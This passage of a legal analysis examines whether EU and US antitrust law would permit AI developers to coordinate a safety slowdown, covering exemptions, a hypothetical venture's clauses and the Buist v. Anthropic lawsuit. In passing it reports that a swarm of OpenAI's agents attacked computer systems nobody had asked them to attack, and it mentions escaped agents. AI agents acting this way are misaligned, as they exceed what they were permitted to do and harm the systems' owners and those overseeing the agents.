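The most encouraging European precedent for a pause is a 1999 decision in which the Commission exempted an agreement between washing machine manufacturers. The manufacturers, who accounted for more than 90% of European sales, promised to stop making and importing the least energy-efficient models. The Commission reasoned that buyers would recover the higher price of a better machine through lower electricity bills, and it also counted the benefit to society of less pollution. Competitors have therefore been able to withdraw a product jointly, partly because it harmed people other than its buyers. However, the manufacturers withdrew their worst machines and remained free to develop better ones, while clause 4 holds back the most advanced AI models.

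Other aims can also count towards an exemption. The Court remarked in *Remia BV v. Commission of the European Communities* that providing employment can be relevant, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's legal database. But the benefits must normally outweigh the harm within the same market, as an article in Competition Policy International explains. The Commission's 2023 guidelines relax this a little for sustainability agreements. Companies may count a benefit to society, but only the share their customers receive.

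Suppose a delay in releasing a model costs its customers €100 million and spares the whole population an expected €150 million of harm, spread evenly. If 80% of people are customers, their share of the benefit is €120 million, which more than compensates them. If only 20% are customers, their share is €30 million and the delay fails the second condition, although society still gains a net €50 million.

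This gives the developers an argument they lack in America, because a catastrophe would harm their customers along with everyone else. AI safety may not count as sustainability, although the guidelines define the term broadly. The developers would also need evidence for their figures, and the chance of a catastrophe is much harder to measure than the electricity a washing machine uses.

### The research block exemption

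A block exemption spares companies from proving the four conditions one agreement at a time. The Commission's block exemption for research and development agreements, which it renewed in 2023, covers competitors only if their combined share of the relevant market is no more than 25%. The four members together have 80%, so they could not use it.

Smaller developers could qualify for the exemption, but the regulation denies it to agreements with certain serious restrictions. Partners may not limit one another's output or sales, with some exceptions for joint production and sales. They also may not restrict independent research in unrelated fields, or in the same field after the joint work ends. During the joint work, they may agree not to run competing projects in that field.

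Suppose the four outsiders, with 5% of the market each, set up a safety laboratory. They could agree not to pursue rival safety projects until their joint project was finished. If they added clause 4, they would probably lose the exemption, because the clause limits either their output or research that has little to do with the laboratory's work. They would lose it for the whole agreement, whereas the American research statute continues to protect a venture's other activities. Even clause 1 could be a problem, because the regulation requires all partners to have full access to the final results for further research and commercial use.

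### Clause 2: no release during testing

The members could not easily show that testing is impossible without clause 2, because the venture can test models already on sale, and can test unreleased ones if each developer submits its model early and chooses its own release date. The members' complaint that a developer might advertise its membership and release an untested model is a free-riding argument, so after *Booking.com* it counts only toward an exemption.

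The members would have a reasonable case there if early tests led to repairs that customers valued. The third condition would be harder to meet, because customers could also learn which models to trust from a safety mark that only tested models may carry. The members would have to prove that the mark could not achieve the same benefit, whereas in America the plaintiff would have the burden of proof on that question.

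### Clause 3: stopping work after a failed test

The Commission's department accepted the carmakers' decision to concentrate on liquid systems because each company could still develop and sell other systems. The venture may likewise drop a training method from its own research, but clause 3 goes further than the carmakers' decision by forbidding members to develop their own models with that method.

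The notice of a failed test could be a problem too. If the venture tells three developers that the fourth has stopped work, they learn that its next model won't compete with theirs for a while. The carmakers' exchange of information also reduced uncertainty about what competitors would do, and was part of their infringement. The venture's staff could instead warn every member about the faulty method without naming the developer or saying whether it had stopped.

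An exemption is most plausible for a fault that would also hurt customers, such as a tendency to leak their data. Even then, the members would have to explain why each developer could not decide on its own to stop. The narrower version of the clause, which stops work only on models that fail their own test, would have a better chance.

### Clause 4: the 12-month limit on training runs

Clause 4 would almost certainly fail the ancillary test, since a laboratory can test models and do research while its members train larger ones. The clause's duration is also a weakness, because the court in *Métropole* refused a ten-year limit that was meant to last longer than the new business needed it, and the example venture will not need the limit in its second year.

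That leaves an individual exemption. The 80% market share would not automatically rule this out, since the washing machine agreement covered even more of its market. Those manufacturers continued to compete on price, brand and performance, and the developers would still compete on price and training methods. But the size of training runs is one of the main things frontier developers compete on, and the four largest would agree to stop competing on it for a year.

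Indispensability is the harder condition to meet, because a common ceiling for all members would be less restrictive than a pause, and outsiders could overtake the members within months. The members would probably still lose, although they could at least ask the Commission to consider the risk of catastrophe, which an American judge would have to disregard.

### No waiver from Brussels

Amodei wants an American antitrust waiver so that developers can coordinate, but Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, writes that "Europe has nobody to ask". This is nearly true, because since 2004 companies have had to judge for themselves whether they qualify for an exemption. The Commission may answer a novel question with an informal guidance letter, but the letter does not bind the courts. The Commission can also declare an agreement lawful on its own initiative if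 the public interest requires it, though it appears never to have done so.

There is little sign that it would start with an AI pause. In September 2026 the EU's antitrust chief argued that competition in AI mitigates risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. A senior American official was more open and wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. Even if Congress or the American agencies protected a pause, the Commission could still fine the developers for carrying it out in Europe.

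## Buist v. Anthropic (2026): a slowdown challenged with no joint venture behind it

In September 2026 four subscribers to AI services brought the first lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow AI. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, they accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve their models more slowly. The subscribers describe no joint project comparable to the carmakers' research program in the smog case, so the companies would have to identify one before they could defend a slower pace as ancillary to it.

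### From the July statement to the lawsuit

The subscribers trace the agreement to July 2026, when employees of the leading laboratories published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Huamani reports that the signers, who included senior staff, asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, in which AI builds better AI. The statement is weak evidence of an agreement between companies, because it was addressed to the government and employees who sign a petition do not normally bind their employers.

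Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thought that an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger, and proposed three steps:

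1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each developer gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of continuing access that an employee has. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both its models and its training methods. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for the others.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
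3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Amodei knew that the second step raised an antitrust problem. He called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and wanted the government to mediate between the laboratories, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

That same day, OpenAI's head Sam Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis all publicly agreed. Two days later, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

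Altman's statement was more guarded than it sounds in summary. He welcomed a federal framework of consistent safety requirements and said OpenAI did not need to wait "to begin the work of providing this confidence". He did not say in that sentence that OpenAI would train or release anything more slowly.

### What the subscribers allege

The four plaintiffs sued on September 18 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, they live in Florida and California and pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They want to represent all paying U.S. subscribers to those services, and they ask for a jury trial, treble damages and an injunction.

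The plaintiffs allege that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", as Stan quotes the complaint. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as the acceptance. They have no internal documents, minutes or confidential witnesses, and take all their facts from public statements and press reports.

The plaintiffs also use the discussion of a waiver against the companies. They argue that the companies showed they understood their actions as coordination by asking whether coordination was lawful, and showed intent by going ahead anyway. The first inference is weak because careful companies ask about lawful plans too. If courts treated the question as a sign of guilt, companies would be less willing to ask the agencies for advice.

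The alleged harm is that subscribers pay for products that will improve more slowly than they would have under competition. If slower progress made a subscription worth $1 a month less, each subscriber would have lost about 20 cents in the six days between the essay and the lawsuit, so the injunction may matter more than the damages at first. Over a year, 10 million subscribers would lose $120 million, or $360 million with treble damages.

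The plaintiffs do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that the companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. These concessions do little to weaken their case, since the engineers in the 1978 case lost without anyone having to prove they were insincere. The parties still dispute whether the companies made an agreement and, if they did, whether the law allows it.

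As of early December 2026, the press does not appear to have reported any ruling, motion to dismiss or consolidation with another case. The plaintiffs' account is still only an allegation.

### Arguing that there was no agreement, or that it was ancillary

The companies will probably argue first that they made no agreement. An executive who praises a rival's essay may only be giving an opinion, and Amodei's second step was a proposal without numbers or dates. If the court accepts this argument, the case ends and the court never considers ancillary restraints.

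A company that defends its slower pace as ancillary to a joint project has to accept, at least for the sake of argument, that the project existed and that the pace was one of its terms. Defendants may deny any agreement and argue ancillarity in the alternative. But minutes and budgets that show a serious joint project could also help the plaintiffs prove an agreement that they can now support only with public statements.

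Ninth Circuit law governs the case, so under *Aya Healthcare* the companies would have to show that the slower pace was reasonably necessary to the project. They could not count on the Sixth Circuit's looser test. The plaintiffs can cite the Seventh Circuit's *Deslandes* decision, which put the burden of raising this defense on defendants, though it does not bind a judge in California. They may not need it, because the developers would have to bring in their joint project from outside the complaint. McDonald's, the defendant in *Deslandes*, could at least point to the franchise agreement that contained its hiring ban.

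### Evaluators and common standards as the main agreement

The embedded evaluators are the most concrete part of Amodei's plan. If the four companies jointly hired one team of evaluators to examine all their models, that would be a real joint service, much like the example venture's testing. But Anthropic made its commitment unilaterally, and a contract between Anthropic and METR is not a joint project with OpenAI.

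Amodei's own explanation creates a further difficulty, because he calls the evaluators the key step for the "verifiability of any pacing commitments". In that role the evaluators serve the limit on pace, whereas an ancillary restraint must be a limit that serves the project. A plaintiff could describe the evaluators as how the companies check one another for cheating.

The evaluators also report incidents and assess whether models are safe, which would be worth doing at any pace. The companies could cite that work, but it would help them defend only a short delay. Suppose the evaluators need three weeks to examine a model and the developers agree not to start the next training run until the examination is finished. The developers could connect those three weeks to the evaluators' work, but if they agreed to leave 26 weeks between runs, they would need another reason for the remaining 23.

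Common safety standards have a similar weakness, because companies can write a standard for testing models, and customers can rely on it, even if every company trains as fast as it likes. Amodei's second step lists limits on progress separately from the standards. Requiring each model to pass a test before its developer makes a larger one would tie the standard more closely to those limits, but the requirement would resemble clause 3 of the example venture and have the same problem of controlling each member's own development.

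Lehane's remark may be more useful to the defendants than either. If three of the companies had been working together for weeks before September 12, they may have had a joint project before anyone publicly accepted a slower pace. Pascal Hetzscholdt (2026) published a ChatGPT-written analysis of the case, *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust problem*. It reports that the complaint also mentions a working group active since July and earlier talks about an industry standards organization. An AI-written summary is a poor authority for what a complaint contains, but if this one is right, the companies have some support for arguing that their joint project came before the slowdown.

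The companies would still have to show what the group did and why it needed a slower pace. Engineers can compare tests for biological risks, or warn one another about escaped agents, without promising to delay anything. The group's records would probably be the decisive evidence. Records that deal only with tests and incidents would support the companies' claim that there was no agreement on pace. If the records include training schedules, the companies would need to explain why people working on safety tests needed to know them. Lehane did not name SpaceXAI among the companies working together. If it had no part in the project, it would struggle to defend its slower pace as ancillary to that project.

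The companies might also describe their main purpose as a joint request to the government. In *Noerr* (1961) the Supreme Court held that competitors do not violate the Sherman Act by campaigning together for legislation, even legislation that would reduce competition. But companies can ask for a law without slowing down while they wait for it. The criminal defense lawyers mentioned in *Alston* also wanted something from the government, but their boycott was still illegal.

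### The White House accord of September 29

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came eleven days after the lawsuit, although Trump had rejected the companies' calls for regulation in the middle of the month. Amodei writes that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry.

Courts judge a restraint as of its adoption, so the accord, which came 17 days later, was too late to serve as the main agreement for anything the companies agreed to on September 12. The companies could try to prove that they were already negotiating the accord and that the slower pace was part of the same plan. They would also have to explain why a developer that lets evaluators into its offices must train more slowly than it otherwise would.

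The White House's approval does not amount to an antitrust exemption either, because a recommendation is not compulsion. The plaintiffs stress that no agency compelled the companies to coordinate.

For conduct after September 29, the accord may support a defense that each company decided for itself. If several companies hire embedded evaluators at about the same time, each can say it did so because the White House recommended it, not because its rivals promised to do the same.

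### A venture founded after the statements

If the four defendants founded the example venture in January 2027, it could not excuse an agreement they had made the previous September, because a court cannot treat a restraint as having served a laboratory that nobody had yet planned. As it was for Timken, the order of events would also be one sign, though not a conclusive one, that the venture was a cover for the limits in its new charter.

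The history would hurt the members' defense of some clauses more than others. Nothing in the reported statements resembles clause 1, the ban on using confidential findings to build capabilities. Clause 2 delays a release only while the venture tests the model, so the members could justify it by the length of the tests, whatever their executives had said in September. Clause 4, the 12-month limit on the size of training runs, is very close to what the plaintiffs say the companies had already agreed to. The plaintiffs could quote Amodei's essay to show that he wanted rivals to agree on a slower pace months before the laboratory existed.

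The essay would be especially awkward where Amodei wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He also mentioned the United States' lead, and he was plainly making the usual point that a company that slows down alone falls behind. But an antitrust judge would read the sentence as describing rivals who agree to slow down so that none of them loses customers to the others.

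Holding the September statements against every later project would be unreasonable, because companies that have spoken publicly about danger may well go on to build a real laboratory. Its members would face less legal risk if they negotiated each limit afresh and recorded which problem in the laboratory's work it solved.

### The dispute over an exemption

If a slowdown does not serve a joint venture, the companies need either a law that requires it or an exemption that permits it. Amodei argues for a waiver on the familiar ground that no developer can safely slow down alone. The bipartisan bill of July 2026 on coordinated delays addresses part of this problem. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had also tried to attach an exemption to defense legislation.

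The companies' supporters and critics are sometimes discussing different proposals. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes companies asking Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. A waiver limited to conversations would let developers discuss an incident or a faulty training method with less fear of a lawsuit, but they would still have to defend any agreement on how fast to train.

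A waiver from the Department of Justice, in the form of a promise not to sue, would not have stopped the four subscribers, because only Congress can take away their claim. The July bill might not help the defendants in *Buist* even if it passed, because it requires companies to notify the department before they coordinate.

The political response has been mostly hostile. Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate under an exemption. Trump has called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy" and wondered why the industry's leaders would ask for rules that could bankrupt them. His administration's "moat-digging" remark suggests that it has the opposite worry, that the companies want protection from competitors.

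A slowdown alone would be a strange way to keep out competitors, since outsiders could use the time to catch up. The accusation makes more sense if the leading developers get an exemption for themselves and strict rules for everyone, because smaller companies would then bear the cost of the rules without a say in the pace. That combination also made Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, doubt the companies' sincerity. The worry is reasonable, though a company that sincerely feared its own technology would probably also ask for both the exemption and the rules.

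*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), published in the *Washington Monthly*, calls the request for an exemption "a ruse", but it also proposes a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. The proposal, like Evan Miller's argument about the existing routes, supports joint safety work more than it supports a slower pace. The companies may need only careful rules and good lawyers to talk about tests and incidents, but they would need the exemption for a bare agreement on pace.

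### Amodei's turn to legislation

In November Amodei moved further toward public rules. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes that companies can build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded otherwise. He still wants the industry to slow down, and outlines a law based on five principles:

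- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors
- pacing the frontier of AI

A law like this would avoid the problem in *Buist*, because each company would answer to the government and would not need a promise from its rivals or a laboratory to justify the speed limits.

In September, Amodei also described the second step of his plan as developers coordinating on standards and limits. In November, he summarizes it as "democratic governments and industry" working together to govern the pace of AI. The companies could cite the November summary to show that he never wanted a private pact. The plaintiffs would reply that he wrote it two months after they sued, and that in September he asked for "industry-wide coordination", although he also said then that some of this would need government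 support.

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and taken other first steps toward the five principles. Amodei calls these actions voluntary and unilateral, which is how the plaintiffs say a company should slow down. He also argues that competition can spread good practices. When a safety practice leads someone to join Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies soon take more interest in the practice. He considers such effects "very strong", but acknowledges that the race to the bottom is also real.

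A plaintiff could quote that passage as evidence of a less restrictive alternative. Amodei would presumably answer that setting an example works for hiring evaluators, which reduces a company's lead only slightly, but not for delaying a more capable model.
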